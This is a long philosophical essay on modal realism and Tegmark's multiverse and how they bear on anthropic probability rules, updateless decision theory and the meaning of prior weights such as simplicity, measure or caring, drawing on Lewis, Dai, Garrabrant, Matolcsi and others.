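David Lewis, the halfer about Sleeping Beauty, held modal realism, the view that for every way a world could be, there is a world that is that way. These worlds contain flesh-and-blood people and are not stories or abstract descriptions. Bricker (2014) explains that other worlds differ from ours only in their relation to us. They have no connection to us in space, time or causation, so we can't travel to them. Bricker recalls that other philosophers first responded to the idea with "incredulous stares".

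Lewis argued in *Anselm and Actuality* that the word "actual" works like "here". People in Paris and people in Lima both call their own city "here", but this doesn't make either city special. Likewise, the inhabitants of every world are right to call their own world actual. Lewis posited other worlds to explain what possibility is. On his account, saying that you might have missed the bus means that in some world your counterpart, a person very like you, misses it.

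The physicist Max Tegmark arrived at a similar view from cosmology. *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) sorts proposals about parallel universes into four levels.

| Level | What exists | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| I | regions of infinite space whose light hasn't reached us | starting conditions |
| II | other bubbles formed by inflation, a rapid early expansion | physical constants, particles, number of dimensions |
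| III | other branches in quantum mechanics | nothing further |
| IV | other mathematical structures | the fundamental equations |

Level I alone is enough for an exact copy of you to exist, which Tegmark estimates is about 10^(10^29) metres away. Level IV rests on two assumptions from his earlier *Parallel Universes*: the physical world is a mathematical structure, and all mathematical structures exist in the same sense. This would explain why our universe obeys these equations and not others, since universes that obey the others exist too.

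Tegmark describes Level IV as a mathematical form of Lewis's theory, but the two theories divide reality differently. Lewis counts everything connected to us in space and time as part of our world, so he would count Tegmark's distant regions as remote places rather than other possible worlds. Tegmark also denies that everything imaginable exists, because much of what we imagine has no exact mathematical definition. For example, if we remove the human meaning of the words in "God created Adam and Eve", only a set of three elements and a relation between them remains.

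### Existing rules nothing out

In the empty-room example, a machine creates you only if a coin lands tails. If every possible world exists, the world where the room stayed empty and the world where you are inside it are both real. There is then only one candidate for the whole of reality, and you are in it. Bare exclusion discards candidates in which nobody has your observations, so here it discards nothing.

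You can still be certain that the coin landed tails in your world, but you can't conclude that there is no world where it landed heads. *Parallel Universes* applies the same reasoning to life. Many mathematical structures are too simple or too unstable to contain observers, and we should expect with certainty to find ourselves in one that is neither.

SIA and SSA now have less to disagree about. Take the three worlds from before: A has one person, in a red room, B has one person in a red room and nine in blue rooms, and C has nobody. If all three exist, there are eleven people in the dark. If you are equally likely to be any of them, you are in A with probability 1/11, and after you see red, with probability 1/2. SIA gave the same figures when only one of the worlds was real. SSA gave 1/2 and then 10/11, but if its reference class takes in people from every world, it now agrees with SIA.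 The rules differed over how likely you were to exist, and that is no longer in doubt. (Whether all eleven people should count equally is a question about measure, the weight each world or observer carries.)

Adlam holds that only consistency constrains pure self-locating probabilities. This view becomes much more permissive if you treat all of reality as one world, because how the coin landed, and even which laws of physics govern your surroundings, are then questions about where you are in that world. She could reply that a coin toss is still a physical process, and that your probabilities should reflect what you know about it.

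You might also hold that all worlds exist but only some are actual. Bricker (2014) considers a version of this view in which actuality is an absolute property. You would still know that you were actual, because your own case fixes which property the word "actual" refers to. Bricker asks whether that knowledge is trivial, like knowing that you are here, or substantial. Even if it is substantial, you would have it without observing anything, so it is hard to see how you could update on it.

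### When one large world is enough

Lukas Finnveden has pointed out that exclusion can fail to rule out any hypothesis even without parallel worlds. This happens when a single world is so large and varied that somebody in it makes every observation, whichever hypothesis is true.

The calculator bet shows how this happens. Suppose N people each start 50% confident in a statement X. Each checks it on a separate calculator that is right 99% of the time, and yours shows "true". Under bare exclusion, you discard only the worlds in which nobody sees "true". If X is false, the chance that at least one person sees "true" is 1 − 0.99^N, which approaches 1 as N grows.

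| People with calculators | Chance that someone sees "true" if X is false | Probability of X after bare exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 91% |
| 100 | 63% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 50% |

You update in the usual way with one calculator, but hardly at all with a thousand. If you follow EDT and care about everyone's winnings, you will then bet as an updateless agent would, without adopting any principle against updating.

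One reader objected that you could divide the possibilities more finely and rule out those in which *you* see "false". You could, but that means updating on which of the thousand people you are, which bare exclusion doesn't allow.

This holds only if the world is large and chance plays a real part in it. If there is only one calculator and it never makes mistakes, seeing "true" rules out every world in which X is false. Likewise, in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, if there is only one of you and you can see the million, you rule out the worlds in which the box is empty and take both boxes.

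Suppose there are very many copies of you, each facing a separate predictor who is right 99% of the time. Some copies will see a full box and some an empty one, whatever policy you all follow, so the exclusion step removes nothing. If the copies who see the million leave the other box behind, and those who see an empty box take both, the average prize is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. If they always take both, it is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. An evidential decision theorist who cares about all the copies therefore leaves the other box behind. Finnveden concludes that the exclusion step is an oddity that does nothing in large worlds and gives the wrong answer in some small ones.

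This works only if the agent cares about its copies. A selfish agent still needs to update, as it did in the calculator bet, but it can no longer do so by excluding worlds.

### A mugging with real winners

Nesov designed the counterfactual mugging so that you couldn't count on another you in a different quantum branch collecting Omega's $10,000. But if every possible world exists, the coin landed heads in some of them, however little weight those worlds carry.

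Suppose 1,000 people, each in a separate world, were exactly alike before the toss, and 500 of them see heads. If the 500 who see tails each pay $100, the 500 who see heads each receive $10,000, for a net gain of $4,950,000. The average gain is $4,950 per person, which equals the policy's expected value in the original case. Here it is an average over real people and doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities. Each payer knows that the coin landed tails in her world and gives up $100 so that someone in another world can have $10,000.

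She can't refuse on the grounds that the winner doesn't exist, but she can say that she doesn't care enough about the winner. If she follows CDT, she can also say that her $100 does nothing for anyone in a world she can't affect. Making the winners real removes the question of probability, but leaves the questions of which decision theory to follow and whom to care about.

Christiano's example of two copies, where B gains $2 if A gives up $1, shows how A's choice can depend on whom A cares about. Suppose both exist, in separate worlds, and each has a button, though only A's makes the payment. Before they learn which is which, both will press, because either might be B. Once a selfish A sees the letter "A", it has no reason to press. If both copies simply want people to be happy, their goals don't conflict, and A still presses. Christiano adds that any two selfish agents could gain by committing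 to care about each other. A and B are unusually well placed to do this because they start out as the same person and can easily see what agreement would be fair.

Finnveden asks separately whether you would help a copy of yourself who has just had one different experience, and whether you would help a version of yourself who doesn't exist. Finnveden thinks you could reasonably answer yes to both, and perhaps no to both, but suspects that helping only the real copy depends on a confusion about existence. That seems too quick, because people who give money to real strangers and none to imaginary ones aren't confused. But a modal realist can't make that distinction here, since she thinks everyone in the story exists.

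She could limit her concern to her own world. A commenter on Dai's version of the Presumptuous Philosopher said that he didn't care about mathematically possible structures other than the world he was in. Dai answered that if he expected to meet Omega, he would want his future self to care. The commenter also recognized that if people all over the multiverse each think that only their part is real, they can't all be right. He saw that his position then becomes a moral principle of caring only about your own world, rather than a belief about reality. Your observations also never fully determine which world is yours.

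If Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, the result is the same in every possible world. So if the digit comes out against you, nobody receives the $10,000, even if modal realism is true. An agent that was unsure of the digit when it chose its policy might still pay, but it would be paying for the sake of an impossible world where the digit is different.

### SIA and the size of reality

If you aren't sure that every possible world exists, you can treat "only one world exists" and "they all exist" as rival hypotheses and apply the rules for updating to them. Suppose you think there is a 1/2 chance that A, B and C all exist, and a 1/6 chance for each that it alone exists.

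| Rule | All three exist: in the dark | All three exist: after seeing red |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 75% | 75% |
| SSA | 60% | 33% |
| Bare exclusion | 60% | 60% |

If all three worlds exist, there are eleven people. If only one does, there are 11/3 on average, so SIA triples the odds that all three exist. With a thousand equally likely worlds, it would multiply the odds by a thousand. SIA therefore favours the hypothesis with the most people, and the Presumptuous Philosopher could become almost certain of modal realism without doing any experiments.

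A sceptical prior won't reliably prevent this. Carlsmith points out that you can describe a theory with a vastly larger population in a few words, so the population can grow faster than you lower the theory's prior. A large reality also doesn't need a complicated description. *The Mathematical Universe* notes that a very short program can list all the whole numbers, although most individual numbers take far more information to specify. If you favour simple theories, "everything exists" may therefore have a respectable prior.

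One of Dai's readers defended the philosopher by arguing that the universe has kept turning out to be bigger than people thought, so anyone who had always bet on the bigger universe would have done well. Someone else replied that the Steady State theory implied a larger universe than the Big Bang theory, but was rejected. Even a perfect record would only justify expecting large universes, not odds of a trillion to one.

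SIA can also fail to give any answer. Another reader imagined an endless series of theories, T1, T2, T3 and so on, in which T1 implies a trillion observers and each later theory implies a trillion times as many as the one before. The prior probability of Tn is 1/2^n. The weight SIA gives to Tn is then

(1/2^n) × (10^12)^n = (5 × 10^11)^n

so each theory weighs half a trillion times as much as the one before. The weights add up to infinity, and dividing any one of them by the total gives zero. SIA prefers every theory to its predecessor and ends up giving none of them any probability.

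Counting people becomes a problem even with a single infinite population. In Carlsmith's example, God has a button that creates infinitely many copies of you, and presses it once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Two such infinite groups have no more members than one, so counting gives no reason to favour tails. Yet SIA does favour tails in the incubator case, where heads creates one person and tails creates two. Carlsmith would like to keep such answers even if our universe turns out to be infinite, but doesn't claim to know how.

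He does offer some defence of being certain that reality is infinite. If you picture yourself as one of infinitely many possible people, any of whom might have been created, it would be astonishing for you to exist if only finitely many people were created. People in finite worlds who reasoned this way would be wrong, but you shouldn't expect to be one of them. This makes the certainty easier to understand, but only someone who already accepts SIA's picture of a pool of possible people has a reason to share it.

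An updateless agent leaves modal realism at its prior probability. If it adds up everybody's welfare, however, it still has to compare infinite totals.

### If everything happens anyway

Modal realism may also remove the point of choosing well. Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, asked what could be wrong with bringing about an evil that will occur in some other world if it doesn't occur in this one. He thought our disapproval of doing evil reflects a belief that the actual world is special in an absolute way, which Lewis denies.

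Mark Heller developed the objection in 2003 with a case about two drowning children, which Cresswell (2005) retells in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*. Roz can easily rescue a child on Earth, and Lisa can rescue another on a distant planet. A physical link between their brains ensures that exactly one of them will choose to rescue the child near her. Whatever Roz does, one child lives and one drowns, so Heller doubts that she has any clear duty to save the one in front of her. He thinks modal realism would put us all in her position. Since we plainly ought to save drowning children, he rejects modal realism.

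Lewis had answered Adams in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). He agreed that nothing you do changes the sum of good and evil across all the worlds, so it is futile to want that sum to be different. But he argued that when you want to live, you want this for yourself, not just for somebody somewhere, and you can want in the same way not to be a person who does evil. Lewis thought the problem arose only for an especially pure utilitarian, who wants the greatest total good regardless of where it occurs and who receives it.

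Cresswell finds this a strangely self-centred account of morality. He answers instead that, for a modal realist, "my counterpart saves the child" means no more than "I could have saved the child". That you could have saved the child is part of what makes you blameworthy for letting the child drown, rather than an excuse. He also describes a rule for obligation that doesn't add up the value of different worlds. Under this rule, you should save the child if some world open to you in which you do is better than any in which you don't. Lisa differs from a counterpart because she lives in Roz's own world, so what she does is more than a fact about what Roz could have done.

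That reply depends on using other worlds to explain possibility, as Lewis does. It doesn't help with a copy of you in a distant region of our own space, or with other quantum branches. Pruss (2021) argues that a quantum multiverse destroys the part of ethics that concerns consequences, since the total outcome across branches is the same whatever we do and no suffering is ever relieved. Rules about your own conduct might survive. If branches have different weights, one could also answer that a person who reliably helps others does so in the branches that carry most of the weight.

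In *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, Hill (2022) approaches the objection through decision theory. Suppose you know that your counterpart will do the opposite of what you do, but neither of you can affect the other.

| | Counterpart saves a child | Counterpart lets a child drown |
|---|---|---|
| You save a child | two saved | one saved |
| You let a child drown | one saved | none saved |

Saving the child is better in both columns, so a causal decision theorist saves it. Under EDT, you expect one child to be saved and one to drown whichever you choose, so the total gives you no reason to act. Hill notes that Lewis, who took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, could have given the causal answer but didn't. That answer also requires that saving the child wouldn't have led to another child's death in another world. Lewis's theory evaluates such claims at single worlds, and no single world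 contains all the others, so Hill has to extend the theory with impossible worlds.

An updateless agent that adds up the good in every world is very close to Lewis's pure utilitarian, and it can't use the causal answer. If it is the kind of agent Dai describes, it has another answer. Its choice is the output of an algorithm, which returns the same output for the same input in every world where it runs. Other people will let children drown whatever the agent does, but they aren't running its algorithm. The total good across all worlds is fixed, but its value depends logically on the algorithm's output.

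This answer suits Tegmark's mathematical structures better than Lewis's worlds. Lewis denies that there are necessary connections between separate things, so someone exactly like you up to this moment can either pay Omega or refuse, and each happens in some world. Every person who pays would have a perfect duplicate who refuses, and your paying would no longer settle what the others do.

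## If every world exists, what do the weights in the prior mean?

An updateless agent needs a weight for every possible world. If only one world is real, you can read a world's weight as the chance that it is the real one. If they all exist, every world is real with probability 1, so the weights have to mean something else.

Weighting all worlds equally doesn't avoid the question, because there are infinitely many of them. If each had the same positive weight, the total would be infinite, and if each had zero weight, nothing you did would matter.

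In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai considers four things that a weight might represent and sees a problem with each.

| What a world's weight represents | The problem |
|---|---|
| your belief that it is the only real world | nothing explains why one world gets to be real, and we would be very lucky that it contains life |
| your belief that you are in it, when all worlds are real | before observing anything, you have no reason to favour one world, yet the weights can't be equal |
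| how real it is | nothing explains why some worlds are more real than others |
| how much you care about it | the choice seems arbitrary, though perhaps values are allowed to be |

Once you settle on the numbers, the choice between these readings doesn't affect what you do. Suppose a policy does 10 units of good in an ordinary world with weight 0.9, and 60 units of harm in a strange world with weight 0.1. The policy is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, so you follow it whether you think the ordinary world is nine times as likely to be yours, nine times as real or nine times as important to you. But you could be wrong about the weights if they describe reality, and it is less clear what a mistake would be if they describe what you care about.

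Dai's main worry is that a prior should express total ignorance, yet any particular set of weights already contains some information. Saying that evolution has built useful expectations into our genes doesn't remove the problem, because evolution would then be a kind of updating process and would need a prior of its own.

Dai leans towards reading the weights as degrees of caring, because arbitrary weights are least troubling on that reading. It also suits UDT. If the weights measure how much you care about people in different worlds, conditioning on what you see would mean ceasing to care about everyone in worlds where nobody sees it, whereas an updateless agent goes on caring about them as much as before.

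### Weighting by simplicity

Many people in this debate give more weight to simpler worlds, whichever reading they prefer. They measure a world's simplicity by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that would generate it. A world whose program is n bits long gets a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight. If one world takes 20 more bits to describe than another, it gets about a millionth of the other's weight.

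These weights lead to ordinary predictions. In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), David Matolcsi compares the hypothesis that the sun rises every day with the hypothesis that it rises every day until 1 June 2026 and never again. Before that date, both fit everything anyone has seen, but the program for the second is longer because it has to include the exception. This way of predicting is called Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff, who published the idea in 1964.

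But a program's length depends on the programming language. Matolcsi points out that "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot in the next room" is a very short program in some contrived language. Defenders of the method reply that switching languages changes the weights by no more than a constant factor, which enough evidence will outweigh. But Matolcsi wants to know now whether to go into the next room, and his evidence is limited.

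Solomonoff induction also gives no weight to worlds that a computer couldn't simulate. Matolcsi borrows an example from Dai in which trustworthy aliens say they have a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop running. No computer can do this, so the method would require you to be certain that the aliens were wrong.

### Do simple worlds exist more?

If the weights are objective, they measure how much each world exists. People who discuss this idea call the quantity "measure" or, less formally, "reality fluid".

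The blogger Scott Alexander gives a popular version in *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*. He treats you as a random draw from all possible conscious beings. Since nobody can draw evenly from an infinite set, he weights the draw by simplicity and says that simpler mathematical objects "exist more". With this weighting, most conscious beings live in worlds with a few short laws, which would explain why our world seems to have them.

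An even draw is impossible, so any draw must be uneven, but this doesn't mean it has to favour simplicity. Dai complained that we know nothing about the process that would determine whether it does.

In *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, Nevin Climenhaga objects that Tegmark's theory predicts most observers are Boltzmann brains. A Boltzmann brain is one that forms by chance from randomly moving matter, complete with false memories. Alexander could answer that the observers' measure matters, not their number. He would then need a rule for dividing a world's measure among its observers.

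In *Information-theoretic idealism*, Müller starts with the observer, so he doesn't have to divide a world's weight among the observers in it. He represents everything you now observe and remember as a string of bits, x. A moment later you will be a longer string, xy, with probability P(y | x), which he calculates from simplicity weights. He regards this as an objective chance that doesn't depend on any outside world, so the number of Boltzmann brains with your memories makes no difference. He also proves that, if the laws of physics are computable, these probabilities approach those of ordinary physics as x grows. This shows that his theory can agree with experience, but he assumes that chance favours simplicity and doesn't explain why it should.

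### Charging for your own address

Another way to divide a world's measure is to apply the simplicity rule a second time, to the observers. This is UDASSA, which combines the universal distribution (the simplicity weights) with what its supporters call the absolute self-selection assumption. They credit the idea to Dai, who proposed it on a mailing list in the late 1990s. An observer's weight depends on the number of bits needed to describe the world plus the number needed to locate the observer in it:

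weight = 2^−(bits for the world + bits for the observer's location)

Suppose a world contains a building with 1,024 numbered rooms. It takes 10 bits to specify a room, so each occupant gets 1/1,024 of the world's weight. If two rooms contain people with your evidence, together they have twice the weight of one, as under SIA. But if the building were also twice as large, it would take 11 bits to specify a room, and the two people together would have the same weight as one person in the original building. A theory therefore gains no weight just by positing a bigger universe, which would weaken the Presumptuous Philosopher's case for the larger universe.

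UDASSA can also handle infinitely many observers. If an endless row of people all have your evidence, those farther along take more bits to locate, so their weights can shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum. For example, weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1.

The drawback is that the first person in the row counts as much as everyone else put together. Carlsmith calls this "soul magnetism", because you are more likely to be someone who is easier to locate, even if others have exactly the same experiences. He finds it very unappealing as a guide to who you are and to whom you should care about. He accepts that UDASSA has advantages over SIA and SSA when there are infinitely many observers, or when it isn't clear how to count them, but he doubts that it solves much else.

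Carlsmith also thinks that anyone who claims to know what UDASSA implies is largely guessing, because nobody knows which programs are shortest. The calculation for the building assumes that the shortest program has one part that generates a world and a separate part that finds a person in it. A shorter program might use the same bits for both jobs. For instance, it might treat the code for the laws of physics as a set of coordinates, which would give a lot of extra weight to whoever happened to live at them.

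The weight of a Boltzmann brain depends on how a program locates it. Finding one particular brain in an immense stretch of random matter seems to take a huge number of bits, which would make its weight negligible. But one of Matolcsi's readers noticed that a program could first locate the ordinary you, then search the random matter for the first exact copy. If the extra instructions took 20 bits, that copy would have about a millionth of your weight, which is far more than the first estimate. In some programming languages the extra instructions would be shorter, so the copy would have more weight.

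People could even change how much they count. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi mentions an "obelisk race". If you built the largest obelisk in the universe, a program could locate you by searching for it, which would increase your weight. It is hard to believe this would make you more real or your happiness more important. Matolcsi expects any formal rule to be open to tricks like this.

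According to Carlsmith, Dai has since rejected UDASSA. UDT doesn't need a second penalty for locating observers, because its prior covers only whole worlds, and the utility function determines how much each person in them matters.

### Everything is cheap, but your place in it isn't

The information needed to locate yourself also affects the argument that a Level IV multiverse should get a reasonably high prior because it is simple to describe. The description is simple because a short program can run all possible programs by doing a little of each in turn.

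Suppose the program that runs every program takes 200 bits and a program for our universe alone takes 1,000. The multiverse then has 2^800 times as much weight. But "everything exists" doesn't predict what you will see until you specify which of those programs produced your surroundings. That takes roughly another 1,000 bits, for a total of 1,200, and the advantage disappears. Specifying your location within our universe takes the same number of extra bits on either hypothesis, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

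A doctoral student working on this branch of mathematics made the objection in a discussion with Dai. The student also thought it circular to call the multiverse simple because its program is short, unless you already have a reason to think that reality resembles the output of a program. Dai replied that the multiverse would still be simple under any reasonable definition that doesn't penalise size. He thought that hypotheses of this kind would always keep enough weight to matter in decisions.

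Both can be right because they weigh different things. To predict your next observation, you need to know where you are, so the weight has to account for the information needed to specify your location. An updateless agent doesn't have to work out where it is before choosing a policy, so it can give the whole multiverse a large weight without expecting to observe anything unusual.

### Caring without existence

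Scott Garrabrant accepts a Level IV multiverse but denies that it has a measure. In his view, no part of it exists more than any other, and he gives simple worlds more weight only because he cares about them more.

He explains this in an imaginary dialogue about creatures that evolve in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to a few fixed rules. One speaker hopes the creatures will survive, and still hopes so after hearing that nobody will ever see the outcome and that the computer simulating them has been switched off. But the speaker's hope becomes much weaker after learning that the creatures' world follows different rules, which take millions of bits to state.

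The other speaker asks whether this means no longer expecting to see an orderly world. The first speaker replies that someone who cares more about what they do in orderly worlds will prepare for order, and asks how that differs from expecting it. Matolcsi similarly describes anticipating an event as betting your time that the event is worth thinking about.

The caring interpretation, which treats the weights as how much you care about each world, explains how people prepare for outcomes better than it explains how much they dread them. Suppose a doctor tells you that an operation has a one in a thousand chance of causing terrible pain. If both outcomes happen to versions of you, the pain's rarity doesn't make it any less bad for the one who feels it. Most people would say they worry less because it probably won't happen to them, not because they care a thousand times less about the person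 it happens to. *what does probability really mean*, a LessWrong post from 2022, reports that many people on the site seem to prefer the caring interpretation, though the writer has reservations about it.

Some of Garrabrant's readers objected that it is unfair to care less about people because their laws of physics are complicated, and others called doing so "physics racism". He answered that you can't treat infinitely many worlds equally without first deciding what "equally" means. If two groups of worlds are both infinite, you can match each world in either group with a million worlds in the other, so neither group is larger in any sense that would settle what is fair.

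He thinks simplicity weights are the natural way to be fair. Suppose each world corresponds to an endless tape of zeros and ones that a computer reads as a program, and you care equally about every tape. A 3-bit program runs on every tape that begins with those bits, which is one tape in 8, while a 23-bit program runs on one in 8,388,608. The simpler world gets about a million times as much weight because about a million times as many tapes produce it.

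Dai had suggested something similar, as a way to care about everyone equally while accepting that some people have more copies. This makes the weights look less like a prejudice, but it moves the arbitrary choice to the tapes. A different computer would read them differently, and caring equally about laws of physics or people, instead of tapes, would give different weights.

### The voice and the purple pumpkins

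If every possible experience occurs, you might expect to see more chaos than you do. Fallenstein asks why purple pumpkins don't start falling from the sky, since they do in some possible continuation of your life.

Fallenstein answers that orderly experiences occur too, so having them is not surprising. They would be unlikely only under a measure by which most experiences were disorderly, and the hypothesis is that there isn't one. One reader still thought a theory that predicted order should have a large advantage. That complaint seems fair, because someone watching the pumpkins fall could say just as truly that disorderly experiences were bound to occur. On this view, neither observation is evidence for or against the theory.

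You also can't tell whether your world is really simple. Suppose someone had intervened in the Earth's history to prevent orchids from evolving, and changed nothing else. Physicists in that world would find the same simple laws we do and assume that those laws had produced their world, but the laws alone would have produced a world with orchids. We might be in the same position. Fallenstein thinks that most people who see an orderly world are probably wrong to believe it is simple. But if you care mainly about the simple worlds, it is still best for everyone who sees what you see to act as if they were in one.

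Fallenstein finds most of this convincing and thinks there is probably no measure. But this may be wrong, and if some possible people don't exist, whether you survive until tomorrow could matter far more than it would in a multiverse where every version of you exists anyway.

Fallenstein therefore imagines that a bell rings and everyone on Earth hears a voice announce that they live in a Level IV multiverse without a measure. If the announcement is true, some version of you is about to hear it, though only in a complicated world. You could plan to treat existence as a real distinction until you experience something that disorderly, and only then act as if there were no measure.

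The plan has a cost if there is no measure, because you act on the wrong theory in all the worlds where nothing disorderly happens. Let s be the share of your concern that those worlds receive, and count the benefit of acting on the right theory everywhere as 1. The plan then costs you s. If existence is a real distinction, suppose that the plan gains you 5, because more is at stake. If you are 90% confident that there is no measure, the plan is worth following when

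0.1 × 5 > 0.9 × s

so s has to be below about 0.56.

| How you weight the worlds | s | Gain if existence is a real distinction | Follow the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| strictly by simplicity | almost 1 | 5 | no |
| equal concern for worlds with and without a disorderly event | 0.5 | 5 | yes |
| strictly by simplicity | almost 1 | 20 | yes |

Fallenstein supports the plan on both grounds. An otherwise orderly world with one strange event doesn't seem a million times less important than the same world without it, even if the event takes 20 bits to describe. The stakes also seem much higher if existence is a real distinction. As the last row shows, high enough stakes would justify the plan even for someone who weighted worlds strictly by simplicity.

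Fallenstein ends up believing there probably isn't a measure, but keeps looking for alternatives. One is that some experiences we can imagine, such as seeing the pumpkins fall, may turn out to be mathematically impossible.

A reader asked what you should conclude if the voice said that you did *not* live in such a multiverse. Fallenstein agreed that you should still conclude that you did, because hearing the voice at all would be a disorderly experience. The reader added that the announcement would also be evidence for God, a simulation, a hallucination or a prank, and said they would bet heavily on a hallucination or a prank.

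### Can you choose any weights you like?

If the weights are up to you, it seems you could choose weights that make your goals easier to achieve. One of Dai's readers asked why anyone should use a simplicity prior when they could care only about worlds where their wishes come true. Someone else might care only about worlds where covering yourself in red body paint makes you succeed.

Dai answered that you already care about other worlds and want them to go well, so you don't make this choice, just as you don't change your utility function to give every outcome infinite utility. He asked the reader to imagine conclusive proof that all possible worlds are real. If you still wouldn't put all your money into lottery tickets, he argued, you probably already care more about simple worlds. The reader called this a good point but replied that wishing had failed in the past, and that this seemed to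 be evidence about which world was real. Someone who hopes to win the lottery isn't usually mistaken about their own values.

A critic of Garrabrant raised a related problem. Suppose you believe that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter. In a large enough universe, infinitely many copies of you live in solar systems with such a teapot. You could say you care most about those copies and act accordingly, and nobody could prove you wrong. If you can make any theory fit ordinary behaviour by adjusting your values, the fact that Garrabrant's theory fits is no evidence for it. Garrabrant conceded there was no objective difference between the two cases. He compared his weights to the belief that killing is wrong, which he would hold even if no fact outside his values supported it.

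The critic also imagined two groups of physicists who use different simplicity weights and so prepare for different results from a new particle collider. The experiment can't show that either group was wrong, since the group that prepared for a different result can say that it turned out to live in a less important world. This is a serious problem, because we normally expect an experiment to settle a disagreement about its result.

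The critic suspected that Garrabrant didn't really value simplicity, and would go back to valuing all worlds equally if someone proved that simple worlds had greater objective measure. Garrabrant agreed that he wouldn't count simplicity twice. An objective weight would replace his own, much as someone who discovered that their moral code was objectively correct would go on following it as before. But this suggests that his weights substitute for a fact he thinks is missing, which makes them unlike most things people value.

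Matolcsi also rejects reality fluid, but doesn't see why we should care more about simpler worlds. He would find it about as compelling to rank worlds by how dramatic they are, giving 1/2 of his concern to the most dramatic, 1/4 to the next and so on. He thinks simplicity appeals to us because we have already seen how well simple laws work, so a prior based on it already depends on observation. If a voice from a burning bush told you that you lived in the most just of all worlds, full of spirits and miracles, it would be odd to ignore it because you had already decided to care only about simple worlds.

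He gives simplicity only 0.1% of his concern, and still ends up acting much like everyone else. He admits that he made up the numbers behind this conclusion. A dramatic world would probably contain dragons that ignore gravity, so someone who sees objects falling at the same rate has little chance of affecting the most dramatic worlds. For every other kind of world he cares about, he guesses a 0.1% chance that the best way to influence it is through a world that looks simple, and he divides this by four because such stories seem contrived. Those worlds then get a weight of about 0.999 × 0.001 / 4, or 0.00025, compared with 0.001 for the simple ones, which gives them 20% of his total influence. He lowers this to about 1% because he seems to live at an unusually important time for simple worlds and has little idea what would help the others.

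Dai doubts that people should weight their concern for worlds by simplicity. He suggests that the universal prior looks reasonable because a human brain holds only a finite amount of information, so no one's way of dividing concern among worlds could differ too much from it. If so, an agent that used the universal prior would behave sensibly by our standards but still have the wrong values. He thinks that finding the right values requires a better account of what it means for people to have values, since we don't have built-in utility functions.
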